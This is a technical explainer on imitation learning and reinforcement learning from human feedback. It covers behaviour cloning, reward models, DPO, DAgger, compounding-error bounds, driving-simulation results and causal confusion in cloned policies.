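# Imitation Learning and Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Robustness and Limits

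## Two ways to train on what people do and what they judge

Imitation learning and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) are two ways of training an AI system on data from people. In imitation learning, people do the task and the system learns to act as they did. In RLHF, people judge attempts at the task. A second model learns to predict those judgements, and the system then learns by trial and error to produce attempts that this model scores highly. Engineers had used imitation learning to make a van steer itself by 1990, and the leading chatbots since ChatGPT have gone through both kinds of training.

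A company that wants an assistant to summarise long reports could have its analysts write a few thousand summaries for the assistant to copy. Or the assistant could draft two summaries of each report, and an analyst could say which is better. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI tried both methods on Reddit posts. Their demonstrations were short summaries that people had written of their own posts, and 123,169 posts remained after filtering. For the judgements, they hired contractors to compare pairs of summaries, and they released 64,832 of those comparisons.

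### The two objectives

Four terms from reinforcement learning describe both methods. The *state* is the information the system has when it makes a decision, which here is the report plus the words of the summary so far. The *action* is the next token, meaning a word or part of a word. The *policy* is the rule that gives a probability to each action in each state, and for a text assistant the policy is the language model. The *horizon* is the number of decisions in one run of the task. Stiennon and colleagues kept to summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, so their horizon was a few dozen if each token counts as a decision. But Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that practitioners usually treat the whole response as one action with one score, which makes the horizon one.

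The simplest form of imitation learning is *behaviour cloning*. It takes a set $D$ of recorded states $s$ with the demonstrator's action $a$ in each, and adjusts the policy $\pi_\theta$ to make those actions probable:

$$L_{BC}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big]$$

If the model assigned the analyst's next word a probability of 0.5, the loss for that word is 0.69; at a probability of 0.01, it is 4.6. The loss for a whole summary is the sum over its tokens. Behaviour cloning is called *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) when it starts from an already trained language model.

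This loss does not measure quality. Stiennon and colleagues point out that it does not distinguish important errors, such as inventing a fact, from trivial ones, such as choosing the wrong synonym. It also trains the model to put probability on every summary in the data, including the bad ones.

RLHF needs a number for quality, and nobody can write down the formula for a good summary. The usual way round this is the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives each summary a score $r$, the reward, and makes the chance that a judge prefers A to B depend only on the difference:

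$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores mean a coin toss. A lead of one point means that A wins 73% of the time, and a lead of three points, 95%. Chess players will recognise the Elo rating system, which works the same way. To learn the scores, engineers take a language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and train it on the comparisons. With $y_w$ for the preferred summary of report $x$ and $y_l$ for the other, the loss of this *reward model* is

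$$L_{RM} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

The zero point of the scale is arbitrary, because adding a hundred points to every score would change nothing here. Stiennon and colleagues set it so that the human-written summaries score zero on average. When judges split almost evenly between two options, the two scores end up close, whatever the reason for the split.

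The last step trains the policy against the reward model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, KL\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{ref}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The reference policy $\pi_{ref}$ is normally the SFT model, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalises moving away from the reference, and this penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text that the reward model was trained on. The policy generates the summaries $y$ itself, whereas in behaviour cloning they come from analysts. The reward model then scores them, and the training algorithm makes the tokens of high-scoring summaries more likely before the next batch.

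### Which way the KL divergence points

For two distributions $p$ and $q$,

$$KL(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_y p(y)\,\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

This is an average weighted by $p$, so swapping $p$ and $q$ gives a different quantity. The divergence is called *forward* KL when the data or the target comes first and *reverse* KL when the policy comes first.

The difference between forward and reverse KL shows up when the target has two peaks. *ALVINN*, Pomerleau's 1988 paper on a neural network that steered a van at Carnegie Mellon University, describes a real case. At a fork in the road, the network could output two very different directions, one for each branch, and the steering often swung between them. Suppose that human drivers at such a fork go left 49.5% of the time, right 49.5%, and straight on into the trees 1%. Suppose too that the learner can't represent two peaks, and can only spread its probability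 evenly over the three directions or put 98% on left and 1% on each of the others. The forward divergence is 0.36 for the even spread and 1.59 for the single peak, while the reverse divergence is 0.91 and 0.63. Minimising forward KL therefore selects the policy that covers both branches but drives into the trees a third of the time, while minimising reverse KL selects the one that almost always goes left.

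The two training methods fall on opposite sides of this. The expected behaviour cloning loss equals a constant (the entropy of the demonstrators) plus the forward KL from demonstrators to policy. The RLHF objective, after a line of algebra, equals a constant minus $\beta$ times the reverse KL from the policy to the target

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{ref}(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

which is the reference policy with its probabilities tilted towards high reward. If half the analysts open with the conclusion and half with the background, cloning pulls the assistant towards covering both habits, even at the cost of some muddled hybrids. RLHF can settle on one.

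All of this assumes a policy that cannot match its target exactly, since one that could would reach the same optimum in either direction. There is some evidence that the direction matters even for large language models, despite their flexibility. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained a language model of three billion parameters to match a teacher's probabilities, once with each direction. On recent news that the model did not know beforehand, forward KL reached 38% accuracy and reverse KL 11%. On using software tools, which the model could already partly do, the figures were 66% and 56%. A plausible reason is that reverse KL weights each answer by the student's own probability, so a fact that the student almost never produces contributes little to the loss. Both directions used the other settings from the paper's main experiments, which were run with forward KL, and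 this may account for part of the gap.

### Three choices that often go together

The choice between imitation and reinforcement learning combines at least three choices: whether people supply actions or judgements, whether people or the learner produce the training samples, and whether training maximises a likelihood or a reward. Behaviour cloning and RLHF differ on all three, so comparing only these two methods cannot show which difference caused a gap in their results. Several well-known methods differ from behaviour cloning on only one or two.

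| Method | People supply | Source of the training samples | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning, SFT | Actions | People | Likelihood |
| RLHF | Judgements | Learner | Reward, minus the KL penalty |
| Expert corrections | Actions | Learner reaches the states, expert labels them | Likelihood |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | Actions | People first, then usually the learner | Reward inferred from the actions |
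| Direct preference optimisation | Judgements | A fixed dataset | Likelihood of the judgements |
| Fine-tuning on the best-rated samples | Judgements | Learner | Likelihood |
| On-policy distillation | Nothing directly | Learner | Closeness to a teacher model |

Learning from expert corrections is still imitation, and it differs from behaviour cloning only in the states where the expert has to act. The assistant writes half a summary, perhaps clumsily, and the analyst supplies the next words from there. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) turned this into an algorithm, DAgger, and tested it on a kart-racing game with a human expert and on Super Mario Bros. with a planning program as the expert.

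Inverse reinforcement learning also starts from demonstrations, but it infers a reward that would explain them, which a reinforcement learner can then maximise. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) describes two standing difficulties. The method typically assumes that the demonstrator is optimal, and many rewards fit the same behaviour. One of them is a useless reward that gives every action in every state the same value, which makes any behaviour optimal. Bradley-Terry scores are not unique either, since adding the same constant to all of them leaves the predicted preferences unchanged, but a constant reward could not explain why judges consistently prefer one summary to another.

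Direct preference optimisation (DPO) keeps the comparisons and drops both the separate reward model and the trial and error. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) starts from the tilted target above and solves it for the reward, which gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{ref})$ plus a term that depends only on the report. That term cancels when one subtracts the scores of two summaries of the same report. Putting the difference into the Bradley-Terry model gives a loss on the policy itself:

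$$L_{DPO} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

DPO trains the policy to raise the probability of the preferred summary relative to the rejected one, measured against the reference policy. Training needs no fresh samples. Many people classify DPO as RLHF because the data and the formal optimum are the same, but its procedure is supervised learning on a fixed dataset, like SFT. It belongs with RLHF for questions about bad judgements, though it may well belong with behaviour cloning for questions about unfamiliar states.

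Fine-tuning on the best-rated samples, or rejection sampling, is the plainest mixture. The assistant writes several summaries of each report, the reward model scores them, and the assistant then does ordinary SFT on the winners. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the two methods in language models, cite a result that ties this kind of curated SFT to reinforcement learning. Let $R$ be 1 for a sample that passes the filter and 0 for one that fails, and let $q$ be the policy that wrote the samples. Since $z \ge 1 + \log z$ for any positive $z$,

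$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[R] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{q(y)}R\right] \ge \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\left[R\left(1+\log\frac{\pi(y)}{q(y)}\right)\right]$$

The right-hand side is the log-likelihood of the winners, up to scaling and a constant, so imitating the winners raises a lower bound on the chance of producing a winner. The bound is exact when $\pi$ equals $q$ and loosens as $\pi$ moves away from $q$, which is a reason to draw new samples periodically.

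The survey by Jiang and colleagues goes further and presents all SFT as a special case of reinforcement learning. Suppose the policy writes a summary and receives a reward of $1/\pi(y\mid x)$ if it matches the analyst's word for word, and zero otherwise. The expected gradient is then exactly that of SFT. The algebra is right, and it has the odd implication that a demonstration to which the model gave a one-in-a-million probability carries a reward of a million. But the survey overstates the result when it concludes that combining the two objectives reduces to reinforcement learning. This "reward" contains no judgement beyond the demonstration itself. It changes with the policy's own probabilities, and it is zero for every summary except the analyst's, including any that the analyst would have liked better.

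On-policy distillation works like expert corrections, except that the expert is a model. A student model generates text, and at each token a teacher model supplies its probabilities for every possible next token. Human data reaches the student indirectly, through the teacher's training. If the teacher was trained with RLHF, the student is imitating a model shaped by human judgements.

### From ALVINN to current practice

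Pomerleau trained the first ALVINN on 1,200 artificial images of roads rather than on a person's driving. The target for each image was the curve that would bring the van to the centre of the road seven metres ahead. The network then drove a 400-metre path through woods at half a metre per second. Two years later, in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau had a person drive for about five minutes at four miles per hour while the network learned to reproduce the steering from the camera image. Afterwards it could drive at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed. Someone who keeps to the middle of the road never shows how to get back to it, so he shifted and rotated each camera image in software to create the missing examples.

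Learning from judgements also had precursors, but the modern version dates from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), by Christiano and colleagues. Reinforcement learning can need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for people to grade in full. So people compared pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and a reward model trained on their comparisons graded the rest. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. On eight simulated robotics tasks, training with 700 human comparisons nearly matched reinforcement learning with the true reward, and about an hour of feedback was enough to train a simulated robot to do a backflip.

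OpenAI then joined the two methods into a sequence for general-purpose assistants. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how they made InstructGPT out of the language model GPT-3, with a team of about 40 contractors:

1. Contractors wrote model answers, and SFT on about 13,000 prompts gave a first policy.
2. Contractors ranked four to nine of the models' answers to each prompt, for 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learned from the rankings. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons.
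3. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty trained the policy against the reward model on 31,000 further prompts, with no human labels at all.

The contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. That comparison shows the combined effect of both stages, since GPT-3 had been through neither.

The sequence has since grown. Lambert traces it through Tülu 3, an open model from 2024 that used about a million SFT examples, about a million preference pairs and then a short run of reinforcement learning on problems that can be checked automatically, such as mathematics. DeepSeek R1 made that kind of reinforcement learning the main part of its training, and also used SFT on filtered samples from its own reinforcement learning run. By 2026 a common pattern was SFT, then separate reinforcement learning for a set of specialist models,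 then on-policy distillation from all the specialists into one student. Kimi K3 used nine specialists, and DeepSeek V4 used more than ten. Lambert stresses that laboratories still differ a good deal in how they train.

*Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), the October report on an agent model that runs on the user's device, describes the same methods in a different order: SFT on a mixture of human and synthetic data, then on-policy distillation, then reinforcement learning. The final stage includes RLHF and uses reward models alongside automatic verifiers and measures of task success.

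## Small copying errors over long tasks

Behaviour cloning trains a policy on the states that the demonstrator visited, but in use the policy acts in the states that its own actions lead to. For example, a small steering error takes a van a little closer to the verge. The demonstrations contain few examples from there, so another error is more likely and may be larger. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that this *compounding error* can make the loss grow with the square of the horizon.

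### Where the square comes from

Suppose a task has $H$ decisions, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, and the expert always takes the same action in the same state. Let $\epsilon_t$ be the probability that the learner would choose a different action from the expert in the state that the *expert* reaches at step $t$, and let $\epsilon$ be the average of $\epsilon_t$ over all steps. We can estimate $\epsilon$ from held-out demonstrations alone.

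Now start the learner and the expert in the same state, with the same luck. They stay together until their first disagreement, and the probability that this comes at step $t$ is at most $\epsilon_t$. From then on the demonstrations give no information about how the learner behaves, so assume the worst, a loss of 1 at each of the remaining $H-t+1$ steps. With $J$ for expected total reward, $\pi^*$ for the expert and $\hat\pi$ for the learner, the shortfall, or *regret*, is

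$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{H} \epsilon_t\,(H-t+1) \;\le\; H\sum_{t=1}^{H}\epsilon_t \;=\; H^2\epsilon$$

One factor of $H$ counts the chances to make a first mistake, and the other counts the steps that this mistake can spoil.

With a 1% error rate over 100 steps, the bound is 100 lost steps, which is the whole task, so it guarantees nothing. The expected loss depends on whether the learner recovers from mistakes. If it never does, step $t$ counts only when all of the first $t$ choices were right, and the expected loss is $\sum_t (1-0.99^t)$, or about 37 steps. If it repairs every mistake immediately, it loses about 1. The quadratic growth is easier to see in short tasks, where losses are still far below the task's length. Without repair, the learner loses about 0.5 steps on average over 10 steps and 2 over 20. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction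 to No-Regret Online Learning* cites an example whose formula fits an intermediate case, where a mistake persists until a second one happens to cancel it. At the same error rate, the learner then loses about 29 of 100 steps.

### Letting the learner make the mistakes

A learner can only get from 37 lost steps towards 1 if it knows how to recover, and good demonstrators rarely need to. DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), the algorithm for learning from expert corrections, collects the missing examples in rounds:

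1. The expert does the task, and a first policy learns to copy the recorded actions.
2. The learner does the task. In every state it reaches, the expert records what they would have done there.
3. The new examples join the old ones, and a new policy trains on the whole collection.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, and the policy that does best on validation runs is the result.

In the DAgger paper's kart-racing test, the track floated in space and a kart could fall off at any point. Plain cloning didn't improve with more laps from the expert, because the laps were nearly all alike. DAgger used one lap of about 1,000 examples per round, and after 15 rounds its kart never fell off. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned Mario often got stuck against an obstacle. The expert always jumped from further back, so the data had no example of getting unstuck. DAgger's Mario kept ending up in that spot during training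 and eventually learned to get out of it.

How much this can help depends on the task. The *recoverability parameter* $\mu$ is the most reward that a single wrong action can lose if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Suppose the learner makes the first $t$ decisions and the expert makes the rest. Increasing $t$ by one gives the learner one more decision, in a state that the learner reached. If the learner errs in such states with probability $\epsilon'$, each increase reduces the expected reward by at most $\mu\epsilon'$. Going from the pure expert to the pure learner takes $H$ increases, so the total loss is at most $\mu H\epsilon'$. With $\mu = 1$, the 1% error rate loses at most one step's reward in 100. With $\mu = H$, as when the car has gone over a cliff, the bound is again $H^2\epsilon'$, which grows with the horizon as fast as behaviour cloning's, even though the learner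 was trained with DAgger.

The error rate itself depends on the amount of data. Let $\Pi$ be the set of policies that the learner can represent, and $n$ the number of recorded runs. The error rate that one can guarantee is then roughly $\log|\Pi|/n$, where the logarithm measures how much information it takes to single out one policy. This gives

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; \mu H\,\frac{\log|\Pi|}{n}$$

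for DAgger, against $H^2\log|\Pi|/n$ for the standard analysis of behaviour cloning. (The sign $\lesssim$ leaves out constant factors.)

DAgger is demanding for the expert, who has to label states as the learner makes mistakes. Driving researchers have often created the states missing from the demonstrations artificially instead, as Pomerleau did by shifting camera images. Nearly three decades later, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), in *ChauffeurNet*, reported that 30 million examples were not enough for plain cloning to handle complex driving. They perturbed the recorded driving to create collisions and departures from the road, and added losses that penalised these events, which produced a model that drove a real car.

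### When longer tasks need no more demonstrations

For over a decade, the quadratic bound was the standard argument for interactive methods like DAgger. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that this argument is much weaker than it looked, at least for the kinds of policies people now train.

The older analysis bounds the error rate per decision by $\log|\Pi|/n$, then multiplies by the number of decisions, $H$, and by the total reward at stake. Each step is tight in its own worst case, but the two worst cases require opposite patterns of mistakes. The error rate per decision is highest when mistakes are concentrated in a few runs that go wrong throughout, while the multiplication by $H$ is only needed when mistakes are spread out, one per run.

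Foster and colleagues count spoiled runs instead of wrong decisions. Let $\rho$ be the probability that learner and expert disagree anywhere in a run. For a deterministic expert it makes no difference whether one measures $\rho$ on the expert's runs or on the learner's, since the two are identical up to the first disagreement. So there is no penalty for moving from the training states to the learner's own. The log loss also fits this way of counting, because its sum over a run is the negative log-likelihood of the whole sequence of choices. If $\Pi$ contains the expert and total reward lies between 0 and $R$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

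$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

and $H$ is gone. With a million candidate policies, 95% confidence and $R=1$, about 1,400 demonstrations keep the regret below 0.1, whether a run has 50 steps or 5,000.

This is consistent with the example of the 37 lost steps. A learner with independent 1% errors per step spoils 63% of its 100-step runs, and it will do worse on longer tasks if its error rate stays at 1%. Under its assumptions, the new bound rules out the rate staying at 1% as the demonstrations get longer, because longer demonstrations contain more decisions to learn from.

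The bounds depend on the kind of expert and policy. Here $d$ is $\log|\Pi|$, and $d_1$ is the same quantity for the policy at a single step. The table omits constants and minor logarithmic factors.

| Expert and policy | Total reward at most $R$ | Up to 1 per step, so $R=H$ |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic expert, one set of parameters for all steps | $Rd/n$ | $Hd/n$ |
| Deterministic expert, separate parameters for each step | $HRd_1/n$ | $H^2d_1/n$ |
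| Randomised expert, shared parameters, worst case | $R\sqrt{d/n}$ | $H\sqrt{d/n}$ |
| Randomised expert, shared parameters, recoverable task | – | $\tilde\mu\sqrt{Hd/n} + Hd/n$ |

The $\tilde\mu$ in the last row is a version of $\mu$ that also counts actions better than the expert's. The rows for randomised experts are probably the ones that apply to human data, since people don't do the same thing every time. In those rows the regret shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations. When reward accrues at every step, the number of demonstrations needed to hold the regret fixed grows as $H^2$ in the worst case.

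Foster and colleagues also proved that no interactive method can beat these rates across all policy classes, even when $\mu=1$. DAgger can still do better when each step has its own parameters, which is rare in practice, or when the expert's behaviour is hard to copy but mistakes are easy to correct. Their example of the second case is a two-step task in which the expert's first move is intricate and random. An offline learner must copy that move, which takes a lot of data, while DAgger can get it wrong and learn the simple correction.

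In the experiments, one neural network served as the expert, and a second network with the same architecture and fresh random weights learned from its runs. One task was Walker2d, in which a simulated stick figure walks by controlling its joints, and another was the Atari game BeamRider. The horizon ranged from 50 to 500 steps, and rewards were rescaled to make totals comparable. Regret was largely independent of the horizon in Walker2d and fell slightly as the horizon grew in BeamRider.

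The result was different in the language experiment, where a small transformer had to close a string of nested brackets of three kinds in the right order. With the number of demonstrations fixed, regret rose with the number of brackets still to write. Foster and colleagues' explanation is that closing more brackets requires a more complex policy, so $\log|\Pi|$ grows along with $H$. The size of the expert network's weights, a rough proxy for complexity, did grow with the horizon. This explanation is consistent with the theory, but it limits the theory's practical use, because many long tasks are also harder at each step.

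The most important assumption is that the policy class $\Pi$ contains the expert. The experiments guaranteed this by using experts that were neural networks with the imitator's architecture. The assumption may not hold for human demonstrators, who are not such networks.

### Steering angles

The argument about spoiled runs applies only if the learner matches the expert exactly most of the time. A learner can do this when the action is pressing a game button or choosing a word. A steering angle will always be off by some fraction of a degree, so the learner differs from the expert at the first step of every run, and its performance depends on whether small deviations stay small.

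Small copying errors may not stay small over a long task, even when the expert is smooth and deterministic and the system is stable, meaning that the effect of any push dies away exponentially fast. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) constructed control problems with these properties in which every smooth, deterministic imitator makes errors in use that are exponentially larger, as the horizon grows, than the error achievable on the expert's data. For example, a deviation that grows by 5% per step is over 130 times as large after 100 steps.

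The proof uses two systems, each with an expert that stabilises it but would destabilise the other. The demonstrations are too few for the learner to tell which system it is facing. A policy that does nothing would be safe in both systems, but it would not imitate the expert. Any policy that copies the demonstrations well enough will destabilise one of the two. The result covers every algorithm that learns only from the expert's data, including inverse reinforcement learning and offline reinforcement learning.

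Simchowitz and colleagues also found ways to limit this growth in error, some of which robotics engineers were already using. One is *action chunking*, in which the policy commits to several actions at a time and carries them out without using new observations. During the chunk, the learner's errors don't feed back into its next decisions, and a stable system has time to settle. Another is the diffusion policy, which generates actions with a diffusion model, a kind better known for generating images. In simulations on one of the hard systems, plain cloning suffered badly from compounding error, a diffusion policy did better, and chunks of four or eight actions improved it further. Over time, though, sending no control signal at all beat every learned policy. Simple cloning also works if the demonstrations vary enough around the usual path, which gives theoretical support for Pomerleau's shifted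 images. For unstable systems in general, however, no method that learns only from demonstrations can avoid exponential growth in error.

These are worst cases. Walker2d has continuous actions too, and its regret stayed flat.

### Does the problem exist for language models?

A language model writing an answer has an unusually predictable environment, because each action only appends a token to the text and nothing else changes it. Tokens are discrete, training uses the log loss, and the model uses the same parameters at every position, so most of Foster and colleagues' conditions hold.

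Appending text is still enough to cause a distribution shift. Once a model has written a wrong digit in the third line of a calculation, it must continue from text that careful demonstrators rarely produced. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) analyses this setting, treating next-token prediction as a case of behaviour cloning. Output quality need not fall with length if the model class contains the process that produced the training text, but it can if the class doesn't. The paper measures how far a model's distribution is from the target by the squared Hellinger distance, which is zero when the two are identical. In its example, some model in the class is within $\epsilon^2$ of the target, but next-token prediction selects one whose distance is of order $\epsilon^2H$, up to a ceiling, where $H$ is the length of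 the text in tokens. If the best model's distance is 0.001, the trained model's could be around 0.5 for a text of 500 tokens, give or take a constant factor.

Changing the loss function can only partly solve this problem. Rohatgi and colleagues proved that for any objective that sums a loss over tokens, including those used by interactive methods, the error grows in proportion to $H$ in the worst case. A different estimator avoids this growth in principle but is impractical to compute. They also showed that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can remove the growth entirely for a simple class of models.

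Language models commonly imitate sources they cannot match exactly, as when a small model imitates a much larger one or any model imitates the whole internet. Compounding errors are therefore a real problem for them, though I would not go as far as those who, like Yann LeCun in 2023, have speculated that this is a fundamental limitation.

 

The usual form of that argument compounds a fixed error rate per token over thousands of tokens. It assumes that the rate doesn't fall with more data and that the model never repairs a mistake. A model can't delete a wrong digit, but it can append a correction if its training covered such situations. On-policy distillation provides this training, using labels that are easy to get from the teacher model.

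An early result suggests that copying errors matter more when the learner wrote more of its own input. The DAgger paper also tested handwriting recognition, where the policy reads a word letter by letter and sees its own previous guess. Training with the correct previous letter gave 83.6% accuracy, and DAgger gave 85.5%. The gain was small, and earlier guesses made up only a small part of the input. In a long answer from a language model, by contrast, the model wrote most of the recent text itself.

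Mistakes can be harder to undo when an agent runs commands and edits files. If it deletes the only copy of a file, it cannot recover the file by generating more text, and $\mu$ can be as large as the total loss possible over the rest of the task.

### What reinforcement learning needs instead

If a learner is bound to make some mistakes, it matters which ones. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) points out that a learner can't tell from demonstrations alone which mistakes are serious, so it has to interact with the environment to find out.

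In reinforcement learning, the policy produces its own training runs, so it trains in the states it reaches. A simulated van that drifts towards the verge receives less reward there. The algorithm makes the actions that led to the verge less likely and the actions that led back more likely, even if no person demonstrated a recovery. Changes to the policy then change the states in the next batch of training runs.

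But the reward then has to be right in all of those states, including ones that no person has demonstrated or judged. A reward model trained on a fixed set of human comparisons is itself a supervised model, so it can also receive inputs unlike its training data. RLHF therefore moves the distribution shift from the policy to the reward model. The learner also needs an environment to practise in. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) note in *Physical AI*, a survey of robotics, that real-world attempts take time, equipment and human effort, and that a failure can leave a robot in a state where it cannot continue its original plan.

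Driving in simulation partly avoids both difficulties. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu et al., 2022), a study from Waymo and Google, used more than 100,000 miles of recorded driving in San Francisco. Its reward consisted of two hand-written rules that penalised the car for coming within a metre of another vehicle or the edge of the road. These rules apply anywhere on the map but contain almost nothing about how to drive well, so the combined method added the behaviour cloning objective to the reward, with one imitation update for every eight reinforcement learning updates.

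The table gives results for policies trained on the hardest 10% of scenes. A failure is a collision or a departure from the road within a ten-second scene, and progress is the distance covered relative to the human driver.

| Method | Trains on its own driving | Uses the reward | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes | Failures, all scenes | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | No | No | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
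| Closed-loop imitation | Yes | No | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | Yes | Yes | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Imitation plus reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

In the headline result, the combination had 38% fewer failures on the hardest scenes than closed-loop imitation, which practises in the simulator but gets no reward. It had 55% fewer than plain behaviour cloning. Practice alone accounted for about half of that 55% reduction, though the methods also differed in other design details. Over all scenes, closed-loop imitation did slightly better than the combination, but the difference was within the variation between training runs. The reward therefore helped in rare, dangerous situations, where demonstrations are scarce.

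Two features of the set-up bias the comparison in opposite directions. The combined policy covered less ground than the imitators, which gave it fewer chances to crash. Adding a small reward for progress recovered much of the distance without a major loss of safety. However, the other vehicles replayed their recorded paths and could not react, which counted against the combined policy. When Lu and colleagues examined 40 of its failures, 15 were collisions in which a replayed vehicle ran into the policy's car, which was no longer where the human driver had been. For closed-loop imitation, 6 of 40 failures were collisions of this kind.

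Reinforcement learning alone performed worst over all scenes. It swerved, accelerated abruptly and covered only 71% of the distance. The choice of demonstrations also mattered a good deal. Training behaviour cloning on the hardest tenth of scenes instead of all of them cut its failure rate on the hardest 1% from 9.74% to 5.79%, without any reward. Practice in the simulator may also reduce *causal confusion*, in which a policy relies on cues that accompany the expert's action but don't cause it.

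### When the world changes after training

A policy trained by reinforcement learning practises only in its training environment, so it too meets unfamiliar states if the real road is icier than the simulated one. In *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning*, Gahlawat, Aboudonia and colleagues (2025) separate the shift that a policy causes by copying the expert imperfectly from the shift caused by disturbances and a faulty model of the system. The second kind of shift would affect even a perfect copy of the expert.

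The controller has two layers. The upper layer is a policy trained to match both the expert's actions and the derivatives of those actions, which describe how the expert's response would change if the vehicle were slightly out of place. The lower layer, which needs no training, compares the predicted motion with the actual motion and adds a correction to the controls.

Aboudonia and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning*, take the expected disturbances into account during training as well. Their policy has to match the expert under the worst distribution of states within a set distance of the expert's path, and a further term penalises unsafe behaviour. They tested it on a simulated drone that had to avoid forbidden regions. Both methods assume that the expert's derivatives are available, which a mathematical controller can supply but a person using a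 joystick can't easily provide.

Another option is for the learner to stop. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) studies a learner that has full demonstrations from one environment but only recordings of the expert's states in another. The paper's example is a driving policy trained on a sensor-equipped fleet and moved to a new city, where there is plenty of dashcam footage but no record of the steering.

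Many policies will fit the original demonstrations equally well. The SeqRejectron algorithm picks one of them to act and a few others as validators. The acting policy stops as soon as any validator would take a different action. Surprisingly few validators are enough. Suppose the true expert were drawn at random from the same pool as the $K$ validators. By symmetry, the chance that the expert would disagree with the acting policy before any validator did is at most $1/(K+1)$, or 1% with 99 validators. The expert is not a random draw, but a game-theoretic argument turns this into a guarantee against every policy in the pool. The number of validators needed depends on neither the horizon nor the size of the policy class.

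For deterministic policies and a fixed cap on total cost, the amount of data needed also doesn't depend on the horizon $H$. It grows with $\log|\Pi|/\epsilon^2$, where $\epsilon$ now limits both the regret before stopping and the rate of needless stops in the original environment. A step-by-step version of the same idea would need $H^2$ times as much data.

The guarantee requires recordings of the expert in the new environment, so it doesn't cover changes that nobody has recorded. It also doesn't account for what happens after the policy stops. Goel and colleagues give the example of a car that pulls over in a blizzard, which works because a parked car is fairly safe. A drone over a crowd would need some other safe way to stop.

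## What a demonstration does not show

A recording of an expert's driving contains the camera's view and the driver's actions, but not the driver's reasons or anything the driver knew from other sources. A learner can therefore fail even when every demonstration is excellent.

### Braking because the light is on

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a hypothetical car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. Two policies are cloned from the same drives, one that sees the dashboard and one that doesn't. Both predict the recorded braking well, but only the one that doesn't see the dashboard drives well on the road. The other has learned to brake when the light is on, and the light comes on only after it brakes.

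They tested this idea on five simulated tasks: a car climbing a hill, a one-legged hopping robot, and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In one version of each task, the policy also received the previous action, which appeared in the Atari games as a number in a corner of the screen. The networks and demonstrations were otherwise the same, and every policy reached near-zero error on held-out demonstrations. Policies without the previous action approached the expert's score as the number of demonstrations grew, while policies with it needed many more demonstrations to do so or never did. In Pong, adding the previous action improved the held-out loss but made the policy play worse.

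The likely reason is that experts usually repeat their previous action. If a driver changes pedals once in 50 frames, a policy that always repeats the previous action is right 98% of the time on recorded data, but a parked car that follows this policy never moves. Held-out demonstrations can't expose the problem because the previous action in them always came from the expert.

De Haan and colleagues point to a similar pattern in another group's driving experiments in the video game GTA V. A policy that received the car's past positions predicted held-out driving better than one that did not, but it drove about half as far and had 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4 for the other policy. The collision counts varied a lot, and the group that ran the experiments had not tested for causal confusion.

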